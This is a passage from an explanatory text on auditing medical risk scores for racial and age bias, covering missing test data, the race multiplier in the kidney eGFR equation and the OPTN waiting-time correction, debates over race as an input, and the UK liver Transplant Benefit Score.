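For a developer, the effect of missing tests depends on what she does with the untested patients. In this invented example, the illness is equally common in both groups, but doctors test fewer people in group B and wait until they look more ill:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
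| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the illness | 100 | 100 |
| People tested | 500, of whom 80 ill | 200, of whom 50 ill |
| Illness rate among people tested | 16% | 25% |
| Illness rate if untested people count as healthy | 8% | 5% |

The true rate of illness is 10% in both group A and group B. If the developer trains a model only on people with a test result, group B looks more ill. If she counts everyone without a positive test as healthy, as is usual with insurance claims, group B looks healthier. Both models could pass a test on held-back patients, because she would have prepared their data in the same way.

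A low testing rate combined with a high share of positive results suggests that doctors are testing too few people in a group. If the high share only reflected more illness in the group, one would expect doctors to test more of its members. An investigator can calculate both rates from ordinary hospital records, though neither shows how many untested people are ill.

Decisions about admission and treatment leave similar gaps, because a hospital's records can't show how the people it turned away would have fared in intensive care.

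### Patients who never enter the data

Some people are missing from the records because they never reached the hospital or ward that supplied the data. Coots and colleagues discuss a possible example, the American Heart Association's Get With The Guidelines–Heart Failure Risk Score. It predicts whether a patient hospitalised with heart failure will die in hospital, and doctors use it to help decide who should be admitted to intensive or specialist care. The developers trained it on patients already in hospital with heart failure. Contrary to expectations, Black patients in that group were less likely to die than others, and the score, which takes race into account, gives Black patients a lower estimated risk.

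Unequal access to heart specialists is one possible explanation. Coots and colleagues cite research showing that having seen a cardiologist at the same hospital was among the strongest predictors of admission to its cardiology service. Black patients were less likely to have seen one in the past year. The Black patients who were admitted may therefore have had unusually good care beforehand and been healthier than Black people with heart failure in general.

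Differences in who gets admitted to a hospital could mislead a model, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in both groups, 20% of hospital patients with severe heart failure die and 5% of those with mild heart failure die. A hospital admits 100 people from each group. In group A, 50 have severe heart failure, and 12.5% of the group die. In group B, only 20 do, because many of the sickest people have no cardiologist to refer them, and 8% of the group die. If the records don't show severity and the model has each patient's group as an input, it will predict an 8% risk of death for group B. That would be much too low at another hospital where half of group B's patients have severe heart failure, since 12.5% of the group would die there.

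Critics worry that the real score steers intensive care away from Black patients. Coots and colleagues reply that a lower score is not in itself evidence of bias, because non-Black patients in this setting may really be at greater risk and need the care more. But they also warn against using the score where patients differ from those in the training data, such as at safety-net hospitals. These hospitals treat many poor or uninsured people, and their Black patients may be sicker than those the developers studied. Both points can be right, because a score can be accurate for the patients in its training data but wrong for patients at another hospital.

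The explanation based on access is plausible but unproven. The research on cardiologists concerns who gets into the cardiology service, whereas the score's developers studied people hospitalised with heart failure, some of whom may have been on general wards. Poor access could also lower the death rate if people without a regular doctor go to hospital with mild episodes that a clinic could have treated, since most of these patients would survive.

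Even a large difference in death rates may have a simpler cause. In the 2023 oximeter study's analysis of missed treatment, 41% of the Black patients died or left for a hospice, compared with 48% of the White patients, but the Black patients were also younger, averaging 62 years old against 69. A surprisingly low death rate in a disadvantaged group is therefore a reason to investigate how its members entered the data. An investigator should compare the groups' ages, how ill they were on arrival and who referred them. The most informative test is to run the score at a hospital that admits a different mix of patients and see whether it underestimates deaths there.

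### A clinical standard that misses pain

Blood tests provided a standard for judging diabetes diagnoses and oximeter readings, but for knee arthritis the accepted standard may itself be the problem. Radiologists grade the damage they see on an X-ray, and Black patients report more pain on average than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade may leave out some of the damage that causes pain. Which explanation is right matters for treatment, because surgeons consider the grade when deciding whether to offer a knee replacement, and a patient with severe pain but a mild grade may not be offered one.

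*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how Pierson and colleagues used X-rays from a long-term study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network, a model that can find patterns directly in images, on X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295. They trained it mainly to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, and also to predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

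They measured the gap in pain between groups after allowing for severity. In simplified form, this means fitting

pain = a + b × severity + d × group

where d is the average difference in pain between groups at the same severity. They could then compare d when severity meant the radiologists' grade with d when it meant the network's prediction. The racial gap was smaller with the network's prediction, which suggests that the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the grade left out. If all the extra pain had come from outside the knee, the network should have found nothing in the images to explain it.

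The hip-fracture model described earlier apparently relied on clues about how hospitals handled their patients. The network could similarly have reduced the gap without detecting any damage, by using clues to race in the X-rays to predict more pain for Black patients. To rule this out, an investigator would check whether the network also predicts pain better than the grade does among patients of the same race.

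*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the project as unusual because it aimed to remedy a disparity. The project also supports the argument by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues that algorithms can help expose unfairness in human decisions. Doctors had used X-ray grades for decades before a model showed how much pain the grades failed to explain. But this finding depended on the label the network was trained to predict. If Pierson and colleagues had trained it only to reproduce the radiologists' grades, it would have learned to leave out the same damage, and a high accuracy figure would have made the grades look more trustworthy.

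Reported pain is an imperfect label too, because people describe similar pain differently. But it is closer than an X-ray grade to what a knee replacement is meant to treat, which is pain. Using the network's measure alongside the grade could make more Black patients eligible for surgery, but it would not show how much the operation would help them.

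## Checking the inputs and the use of race

Knowing whether a score uses race as an input does little to settle whether it is racially biased, though many people who suspect bias check this first. The commercial cost score did not use race, yet it put healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients. The standard formula for kidney function did use race. Its defenders say this corrected the estimates and made them more accurate, while its critics say it harmed Black patients by keeping them waiting longer for transplants.

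### A kidney formula with a multiplier for race

Kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product from muscle, out of the blood. It is difficult to measure directly how fast the kidneys filter, so doctors estimate it from the creatinine level and a few facts about the patient. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower number means worse kidney function.

An equation from 2009, called CKD-EPI, multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 milligrams per decilitre, it is

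eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.7)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (× 1.159 if Black)

If a White woman and a Black woman are both 57 and both have a creatinine of 2.8, the White woman's kidney function is estimated at 18.0 and the Black woman's at 20.9. In the United States, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, patients can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once their kidney function falls to about 20, so only the White woman can begin now. Waiting time is one of the most important factors in who gets a kidney.

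The equation multiplies a Black woman's estimated kidney function by 1.159. Her waiting time for a transplant therefore starts only when her estimate before multiplication falls to 17.3, because 17.3 × 1.159 is about 20, the limit. If that estimate falls by two points a year, she reaches the limit about 16 months later than a White woman with the same blood tests. An older equation raised Black patients' estimates even more, by 21%, according to DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation*.

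The multiplier came from studies in the 1990s that found more creatinine in the blood of Black participants. Researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, an explanation that HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls a misconception and a stereotype. If Black patients did produce more creatinine, the same blood level would indicate healthier kidneys, and raising the estimate would make sense.

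### Was the multiplier right?

Coots and colleagues argue that the race multiplier largely did what its developers intended, which was to calibrate the estimates of kidney function for both groups. When hospitals began to drop the multiplier and report the "White/other" figure for everyone, they tended to underestimate Black patients' kidney function. That may have led to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment.

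Critics doubt the evidence behind the multiplier. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that it rested partly on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) found that common estimates of kidney function did not match direct measurements well in 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. They also found that patients reached an estimate below 20 sooner without the race term, which is almost inevitable because removing the multiplier lowers their estimates.

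The poor match matters more, because a multiplier can be right on average and still be badly wrong for an individual. With a strict limit at 20, someone can lose years of waiting time because of an error of two or three points. The multiplier was also applied either in full or not at all, so a woman with one Black and one White parent would get either 18.0 or 20.9, depending on which race somebody recorded for her.

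In 2021 a task force from two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. Its developers refitted the whole equation instead of just deleting the multiplier. For the same women it is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.7)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012

Both women now get 19.1, so both qualify. But a 57-year-old White woman whose old estimate was 19.5 would get 20.7 from the new equation and have to wait. If the 2009 equation was accurate for both groups, the new one underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in everyone else. No equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex can avoid this if Black and White people with equally healthy kidneys have different creatinine levels.

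Measuring cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, could make race unnecessary in the equation. Coots and colleagues report that a version that uses cystatin C instead of race is approximately calibrated for both groups. According to Pharmacy Times (2026), international guidelines from 2024 oppose including race in kidney equations, and equations that combine creatinine with cystatin C are promising when doctors need more precision, for example to set drug doses.

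Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers might want more Black patients to receive kidneys, even if some of them are healthier than White patients who don't get one. But they think policymakers should address that trade-off directly. An estimate of kidney function that is too low might help a patient get onto the transplant list, but it might also lead her doctor to treat her for a disease she doesn't have.

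### Giving back lost time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for sharing organs, banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022. The ban did not help Black patients already on the list whose waiting time had started late. In December 2022 the network's board unanimously approved a fix, described in OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Hospitals had to search for evidence, such as old blood tests, that a Black patient would have qualified earlier without the race term. If they found it, the network would backdate the patient's waiting time. Hospitals had from 5 January 2023 to 3 January 2024 to go through their lists.

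Good Morning America describes a patient named Evans whose waiting time start date moved from April 2019 to 2015 after the recalculation. Many others had to wait for their hospitals to recalculate theirs. By July 2023, OPTN had recorded 6,103 completed changes, but only 12 of the 232 active kidney programmes had confirmed that they had finished.

The best evidence on the results is a study by Khazanchi and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years (HealthDay, 2026). Half of them gained between 0.9 and 3.0 years, and one gained 21.2 years, according to HCPLive. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of the candidates received a kidney during the study, though some would have received one without the extra time.

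The researchers estimated the policy's effect by comparing the trend in transplant rates before January 2023 with the trend afterwards. The rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. The rate for everyone else rose by 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Both rates then declined by about 0.1 per 1,000 listings each month.

Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the gains had levelled off because the policy corrected a past harm, and that correction is now complete. This is plausible, but the rate fell just as fast among other candidates, so something else probably contributed.

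The results do not prove that helping Black patients took no kidneys from anyone else, although several physicians read them that way. With a fixed supply, when one patient moves up, another has to wait longer. Black patients make up about 30% of the list, so 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 of their listings would mean about 2.3 fewer per 1,000 for everyone else. A growing supply could easily hide a loss of that size, as Khazanchi himself cautioned in Oza (2026), *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*. It would still be reasonable to think the repair was just, because the patients who moved up had lost their places through a formula that the network now rejects.

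### Patients the repair could not reach

To get waiting time back, a patient needs an old blood test that her hospital can find. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes 274 Black patients at one transplant centre who were eligible for extra time. Only 109 got it, while 104 had no suitable laboratory records. The other 61 had left the list, died or already had a transplant.

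Nationally, CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings were changed in the year after the policy began. Some of the other candidates had never lost any waiting time, but others learned they had kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to submit. Some hospitals also had fewer staff to search for records held elsewhere. Khazanchi told Oza that the policy may widen some inequities because it favours people who had regular care. The policy corrected an input, but it relied on the same uneven records that distort other scores.

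The repair also takes race into account. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, explains that only candidates registered as Black or African American can receive the extra time, so a patient whose race is recorded wrongly can lose years of it. Since 10 September 2025, stricter rules have required hospitals to have a written procedure for confirming each new candidate's race and another stating which records they will search. Hospitals must also tell all candidates whether they found supporting documents. The committee behind these rules considered a standard list of records to search but rejected it because hospitals have access to different systems.

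The race term was only one of the obstacles for Black patients. *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise* reports that within five years of joining the waiting list, 75.9% of White candidates had received a transplant, compared with 58.1% of Black, 58.1% of Hispanic and 56.4% of Asian candidates. The old equation had no multiplier for Hispanic or Asian patients, yet they were no more likely to receive a transplant than Black patients, so the multiplier is unlikely to explain most of the gap between Black and White candidates.

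Lung tests raise a similar problem with money at stake. Doctors compare how much air a person can blow out with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and older equations set that amount lower for Black people. Suppose that a man blows out 2.8 litres. If the expected figure is 4.0 litres, he is at 70% of normal. If the equation lowers the expected figure to 3.4 litres because he is Black, he is at 82%, and he would not qualify for a compensation scheme that pays only below 80%. Khazanchi told Oza that race-based lung tests affect workers' compensation, and he wants policies to repair that harm too. But removing race from the equations would not help every Black patient, because someone who needs good lungs to qualify for a job or an operation would look less fit.

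### The case for leaving race out

The best-known case against race terms is *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. They collected formulas that use race from cardiology, kidney medicine, obstetrics, cancer care and other fields, and warned that many of them "may direct more attention or resources to white patients" (quoted in Manski, 2022, *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*). They want doctors to ask whether a plausible causal mechanism justifies each race term.

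The demand for a mechanism makes sense because race is a crude category. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, by the American health-policy organisation KFF, notes that racial categories correspond poorly to genetic ancestry, and that using them in medicine may reinforce the disproven idea that race is biological. Once a formula contains a race term, a difference caused by poverty or poor care can start to look like a biological fact about Black people, which gives doctors less reason to look for its cause.

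One childbirth calculator estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean, and gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than otherwise similar White women. A vaginal birth usually means a quicker recovery and less risk of infection. Coots and colleagues think the race term probably captured factors the calculator did not measure, such as income, education and access to care. If so, a woman could be steered towards surgery because other women of her race had received worse care.

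The calculator's developers later produced a version without race that was about as accurate overall, which suggests that removing race need not make the calculator much less accurate. However, they did not report its accuracy for each racial group. Coots and colleagues point out that Black and Hispanic women had lower rates of successful vaginal birth in earlier studies. An overly optimistic estimate could lead some of them to attempt a vaginal birth and suffer avoidable complications.

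KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

### The case for keeping race in

Manski, an economist, argues that removing a predictive input harms patients of every race. A race-aware model estimates P(illness | x, z), where x is the usual inputs, such as age and weight, and z is race. A race-unaware model estimates P(illness | x). A doctor who knows the first probability can still make the decision she would have made with the second, so knowing it cannot make her best decision worse. It improves her decision whenever the two probabilities would lead her to choose different care.

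Here is an invented example with two groups of equal size and a test that is worth having if the risk of illness is above 1.5%:

| Age | Risk in group A | Risk in group B | Risk if the model ignores group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The race-unaware model recommends the test to nobody at 40 and to everybody at 50. As a result, people in group B miss a worthwhile test at 40, and people in group A get a test at 50 whose expected harms outweigh its expected benefits.

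Manski does not think this argument requires race to be biological or to cause illness. Breast cancer calculators use information about whether a woman's mother or sisters had the disease. This information is useful because it predicts cancer, even if nobody knows how much of the connection comes from shared genes rather than shared surroundings. Better measurements might one day make race unnecessary, as cystatin C seems to do in estimating kidney function.

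Manski also considers the objection that many patients find the use of race offensive. He finds their fear understandable, given American history, but knew of no research on how many people object when he wrote. In the international survey described earlier, most respondents were comfortable with calculators that use race. This is some evidence that most people do not object, though it is not specific to Americans. Manski wants opponents to explain why race should be treated differently from other characteristics, and why the social benefit of leaving it out exceeds the harm to patients.

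This argument is strong for a doctor advising one patient about a test that anyone can have. It is weaker when care is scarce, because Manski assumes that one patient's care does not affect another patient, which is false for a donated kidney. A more accurate ranking might still do more good in total, but the patients who move down the list do not benefit, and they might mostly belong to one race. So the claim that race-free assessment harms patients of all races does not carry over to a waiting list.

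The argument also assumes that doctors act in their patients' interests and that the model accurately predicts the outcome they care about. Manski acknowledges that the second assumption can fail. He quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and others, which advises developers to worry more about the label (the outcome the model is trained to predict) than about the inputs. The playbook says that race can help a model that predicts the right outcome, but that a model that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs are.

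### How much does a race-aware model help?

Both sides could be right in principle even if their disagreement makes little difference in practice. Coots and colleagues tried to measure how much it matters for diabetes screening. They used the same national survey as the earlier check for undiagnosed diabetes, and the same label based on both diagnoses and blood tests. They trained two models on age and body mass index, and included race and ethnicity in only one.

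The race-unaware model was badly miscalibrated, underestimating risk for Asian people and overestimating it for White people. Yet at the recommended threshold of 1.5%, the race-aware and race-unaware models led to the same advice for 94% of people.

To value the other 6%, the researchers assumed that every screening test costs the same and every detected case brings the same benefit. They estimated that the race-aware model would increase the total benefit of screening by just 0.2%. A closely related analysis, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), estimates the gain at about $1.50 per person if a test costs $100.

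The gain is so small because most of the people whose advice changes have risks close to the threshold. If a $100 test is just worth having at a risk of 1.5%, then finding a case must be worth $100/0.015, or about $6,667. Someone with a 2% risk who misses the test therefore loses about $33 of expected benefit (2% of $6,667, minus the $100 saved). Most of the people whose advice changes lose less than that or not much more. If the whole $1.50 comes from 6% of people, the average is $25 each.

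This simplified calculation is for models with only a few inputs, and it leaves out the harms of using race, such as stigma. But it gives a useful amount to weigh those harms against. Someone who thinks that including race in a diabetes calculator does more than $1.50 of harm per person could accept all of Manski's reasoning and still leave race out.

The result does not apply to rationed care, where a person near the threshold can lose a great deal. The kidney multiplier also changed decisions only for people fairly close to a limit, but half of those who got time back had lost at least 1.7 years.

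The American Heart Association's newer heart-risk equations, called PREVENT, replaced race with a measure of deprivation in the patient's postcode area. Their developers report that the equations are suitably calibrated for Black people. Coots and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to them would make about 17 million fewer American adults eligible for statins or blood-pressure drugs, and would affect a larger share of Black adults than White adults. The older race-aware equations overestimated risk in every group, so many of these people may not have needed the drugs. We therefore can't tell from the number of Black patients who qualify whether the change was good for them.

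### When an extra input makes a score worse

Manski's argument and the diabetes comparison depend on the model predicting the right outcome. When the model predicts a proxy instead, adding an accurate and predictive input can make the score worse at predicting the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove when this is certain to happen.

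Let Y be the true outcome, such as illness, and Y′ the proxy, such as cost. X stands for the inputs a model already has, and Z for an extra one. The two models are

simple: S = E[Y′ | X]

complex: C = E[Y′ | X, Z]

The theorem says that if

Cov(C, Y | X) ≤ 0

then

E[(S − Y)²] ≤ E[(C − Y)²]

The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. So the condition means that among patients with the same original inputs, those the complex model scores higher are no sicker on average, and may be healthier. The simple model then predicts illness at least as well as the complex model, and strictly better if there is a nonzero probability that the extra input changes a prediction.

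The proof expands the squared error of a prediction P:

E[(P − Y)²] = E[Y²] + E[P²] − 2E[PY]

The first term is the same for both models. The second is at least as large for the complex model, because an extra input spreads the predictions out. Normally the third term more than offsets this, since the wider spread follows the true outcome. But under the theorem's condition, E[PY] is no larger for the complex model, so the third term does not offset the wider spread.

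A corollary gives an easier test for models whose predictions are linear in Z. If, among people with the same X, Z is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse, the developer should leave Z out.

This can easily happen when the other inputs come from uneven records. For example, a group of patients might all have two diagnosed conditions. Half live near a hospital, where doctors find most illnesses, and have only those two conditions. The other half live far away and have a third, undiagnosed condition. Those who live nearby will cost $6,000 next year, and those far away will cost $4,500 because they see doctors less.

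| | Lives near | Lives far away |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed conditions | 2 | 2 |
| True conditions | 2 | 3 |
| Next year's cost | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| Predicted cost without distance | $5,250 | $5,250 |
| Predicted cost with distance | $6,000 | $4,500 |

Adding distance makes the cost predictions perfect, but it also ranks the healthier patients first. On average these patients cost $2,100 per condition. If an analyst uses that rate to convert predicted costs into numbers of conditions, the average squared error rises from 0.25 without distance to 0.73 with it. A developer who tested both models on cost would choose the one with distance, even though it is worse at identifying the sicker patients.

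Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain the same effect with policing. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to end in an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that predicts arrests from both the record and the neighbourhood will wrongly rate them as more dangerous.

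They then tried the idea on the synthetic patient records released by Obermeyer's team. Both of their models predicted future medical costs. The complex one had 150 inputs, including current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The simple one had only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The simple model selected more of these patients at every programme size they tested, and it also selected more Black patients.

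The comparison removed 22 inputs at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from dropping race, past costs or any other input. It also used synthetic copies of one hospital's data. Still, it qualifies the *Playbook*'s advice to focus on the label and not the inputs. A model trained on a biased proxy may be biased with any set of inputs, but some sets make the bias considerably worse.

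The theorem does not support leaving out inputs as a general rule. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random error unrelated to the inputs, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information helps, or at least does no harm, as developers usually assume. Having fewer inputs also does not make a race-unaware model safe. In the example, the data did not include race, but using distance from a hospital still caused harm.

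A developer can use ordinary records to calculate how an input relates to the proxy, but not how it relates to the true outcome, which those records lack. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome in a smaller group of patients. A health plan could examine a few hundred members thoroughly, then compare how well its cost model predicts their illness when it includes the doubtful input and when it doesn't. Such a sample might be too small to train a new model but large enough to choose between two existing ones. If that is impossible, the developer can simulate the true outcome under a range of assumptions and check whether the same choice of inputs is always better.

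## Checking the rule that turns predictions into priority

A score can predict the right outcome from sound records and well-chosen inputs and still lead to unfair treatment, because someone has to decide how each prediction affects a patient's priority. A higher risk of dying moves a patient up the American liver transplant list, but it moved patients down under many American hospitals' plans for a ventilator shortage. If a score overstated the risk for one group, the same error would help its members get livers and keep some of them from getting ventilators.

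An investigator therefore has to check the allocation rule as well as the score. This means finding out what the rule is meant to achieve, over what period it counts results, where its thresholds are and who is exempt. The United Kingdom's system for allocating donated livers shows how much the period alone can matter.

### Two predictions and a subtraction

Until 2018, British transplant centres had first claim on livers donated in their own region and mostly gave them to the patients in greatest need. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, introduced a national ranking. NHSBT explains in its *National Liver Offering Scheme* that the ranking helps to place each liver with the patient "most likely to benefit from it". It expected the change to add years of life and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

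In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how they developed the scheme. They used national records to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated three ways of allocating livers among a separate set of patients, using the first model alone, the second alone, or the difference between their predictions. They compared deaths and years of life under each and chose the difference, which is called the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS).

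Let W(t) be the probability that a patient is alive after t days without a transplant, and T(t) the probability if the patient receives the liver on offer. Adding up these probabilities day by day gives the expected number of days alive. The score counts five years, or 1,826 days:

TBS = [T(1) + T(2) + … + T(1,826)] − [W(1) + W(2) + … + W(1,826)]

A patient who is certain to live exactly five years after the operation gets 1,826 days for the first part, the same as a patient who is certain to live for fifty.

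The original score had 28 inputs, 21 about the patient and seven about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force since October 2025, lists 16 about the patient and six about the donor. The patient inputs include age, several blood tests, kidney support and, for people with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. The donor inputs include age, diabetes and cause of death.

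The score is only one part of the rule. When a donor dies by brain-stem death, NHSBT first offers the liver to patients in immediate danger, then to certain children and people who need several organs. If nobody in those groups takes it, a computer randomly picks one of two lists. It has a 90% chance of picking the main list, which ranks patients by TBS and leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms. Otherwise, it picks a list of people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, ranked by waiting time. Livers from donors who die after their heart stops go to individual transplant centres, whose doctors choose the recipient.

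### What happens after five years

In 2024 Antony Attia, Ben Stutchfield and colleagues, a team led from Edinburgh, worked out how the score treats patients of different ages. They took the blood tests and ages of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease who had attended Scotland's transplant unit since 2002, filled in the remaining inputs with representative synthetic data, and calculated what the TBS would predict. These are the medians:

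| Predicted survival within five years | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| With a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Difference | 712 days | 1,336 days |

The median scores were 706 for younger patients and 1,317 for older patients. These differ slightly from the last row because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between the medians. Either way, the score assigns older patients nearly twice the benefit. Liver disease was similarly severe in both age groups, which had the same median of 56 on UKELD, the British measure of severity, and also matched on two versions of MELD.

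The gap between the two differences is 624 days. Of these, 598 come from predicted survival without a transplant and only 26 from survival after one. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain that the second figure is so small because about 85% of patients live for at least five years after a transplant, so almost every group has an expected survival of about four and a half years out of a possible five. The TBS therefore mostly ranks people by how soon they would die without a transplant, although the main argument for adopting it was that it could also account for survival afterwards.

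Better surgery could not close the gap, because the score counts survival only up to five years. A patient who would live 861 days without a transplant can gain at most 965 days in that time. To match the typical older patient's gain of 1,336 days, a younger patient would have to expect no more than 490 days without a transplant, even if the operation were perfect. In the Edinburgh data, some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could reach a score likely to bring an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

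Here is an invented pair of patients whose futures we know exactly. One is 30 and would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 years with one. The other is 65 and would live 1 year without and 12 years with. Their gains depend on how many years the rule counts:

| Years counted | Gain for the patient aged 30 | Gain for the patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 7 years | 9 years |
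| 20 | 17 years | 11 years |
| Whole life | 27 years | 11 years |

The older patient gets the liver under a five-year limit, but the younger one would get it if the calculation covered a lifetime. The two tie at 14 years, so the older patient would still come first if the limit were doubled to ten. Every prediction here is perfect, so a test of the model's accuracy over five years would show no errors.

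Real patients differ less than this pair. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had a transplant with people who did not, over a much longer period than five years. Patients aged 18 to 29 gained 4.9 years of life, those aged 30 to 49 gained 6.4, those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.3 and those aged 70 or over gained 3.7. These figures also have a time limit, so they probably still understate the gain for the youngest, and the two groups may have differed in ways other than the transplant. The figures don't support the idea that people over 60 gain twice as much as people under 50, but they also don't show that the youngest patients always gain the most.

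### The warning in 2015

The working group that recommended the score began in November 2013. It was asked to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later, it chose transplant benefit. In 2015, three years before the scheme started, a patient group told officials that counting survival only up to five years would underestimate what younger people gain. Narayanan and colleagues reprint this warning, which contains two arguments.

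One of the patient group's two arguments is about arithmetic. If the aim is to add years of life, a rule that ignores every year after the fifth measures the wrong thing, and anyone can confirm this by calculation. The group also made the moral argument that young people have not yet had the chance to live their lives, and that a long wait can deprive them of a career or a family. Someone could accept the arithmetic but reject the moral argument because they believe that a year of life is worth the same at any age, or that the person closest to death should always come first.

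The developers set the limit because they had only five years of follow-up data readily available. This was reasonable, since researchers must wait to learn how long people live after a transplant, and a thirty-year forecast would have to rely on patients who had their operations under older methods. Counting whole lifetimes would also push people from poor districts down the list, as the perfect ventilator score did, and could meet the same objection from older patients as the American kidney proposal.

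Still, a shortage of data explains why the developers used a five-year limit, but not why they didn't correct for its effect on younger people or at least publish that effect. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the developers' 2024 paper briefly discusses the limit as a weakness but does not mention that it lowers younger patients' priority. Public information about the scheme listed all the inputs, which may have encouraged people to look for unfairness there instead of in the outcome.

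A *Financial Times* investigation made the problem widely known in November 2023. It centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who discovered by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about the score and could not overrule it, and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist. It let her change one input at a time, so she saw how the score treated younger people without needing access to the code.

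### A tumour that appeared to prolong life

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, had found a different fault with the same method. They simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then added cancer without changing anything else. A small tumour roughly doubled the patients' predicted survival without a transplant, and a large one raised it by about half. Longer survival without a transplant means a smaller benefit from having one, so cancer made an offer less likely.

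The likely cause is that the developers built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different data. Many people with liver cancer join the list while their liver still works fairly well, so as a group they may outlive people whose liver is failing. Each model's predictions could be right on average for its own patients. But the allocation rule puts both groups in one queue, where the relevant comparison is between patients who are equally ill apart from the tumour. An investigator who checked each model separately, or read its weights, could easily miss the problem.

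In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the TBS. They were 58% more likely (plausible range 22% to 106%) than patients with liver disease alone to die or leave the list because their condition had worsened.

NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models on 4 October 2022, partly to correct this. In May 2023 it also stopped using whether a patient was in hospital at the time as an input for patients without cancer, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Neither update changed the five-year limit. In April 2025, seven patient groups asked for an update on whether the cancer correction had worked (joint statement in PSC Support's *NLOS Review*, 2025).

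### What the score has in its favour

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival after a transplant did not get worse. Patients also lived longer from the day they joined the list. Attia and colleagues, among the score's leading critics, accept that short-term deaths on the list declined. They add that the death rate became equal across age groups as livers went to older people instead of younger ones. If the purpose of the list is to keep people alive until a liver arrives, the new system helped older patients, whom the old one was failing.

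This strongly supports the scheme as a whole, but not necessarily the score. In 2018 the country also began sharing livers nationally instead of regionally, so very ill patients in areas with too few livers could receive them from elsewhere. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change, along with a better measure of need, explains the improvement. The before-and-after figures cannot separate the effects of the two. The developers' simulations compared the score directly with other rules, but only for patients in past records.

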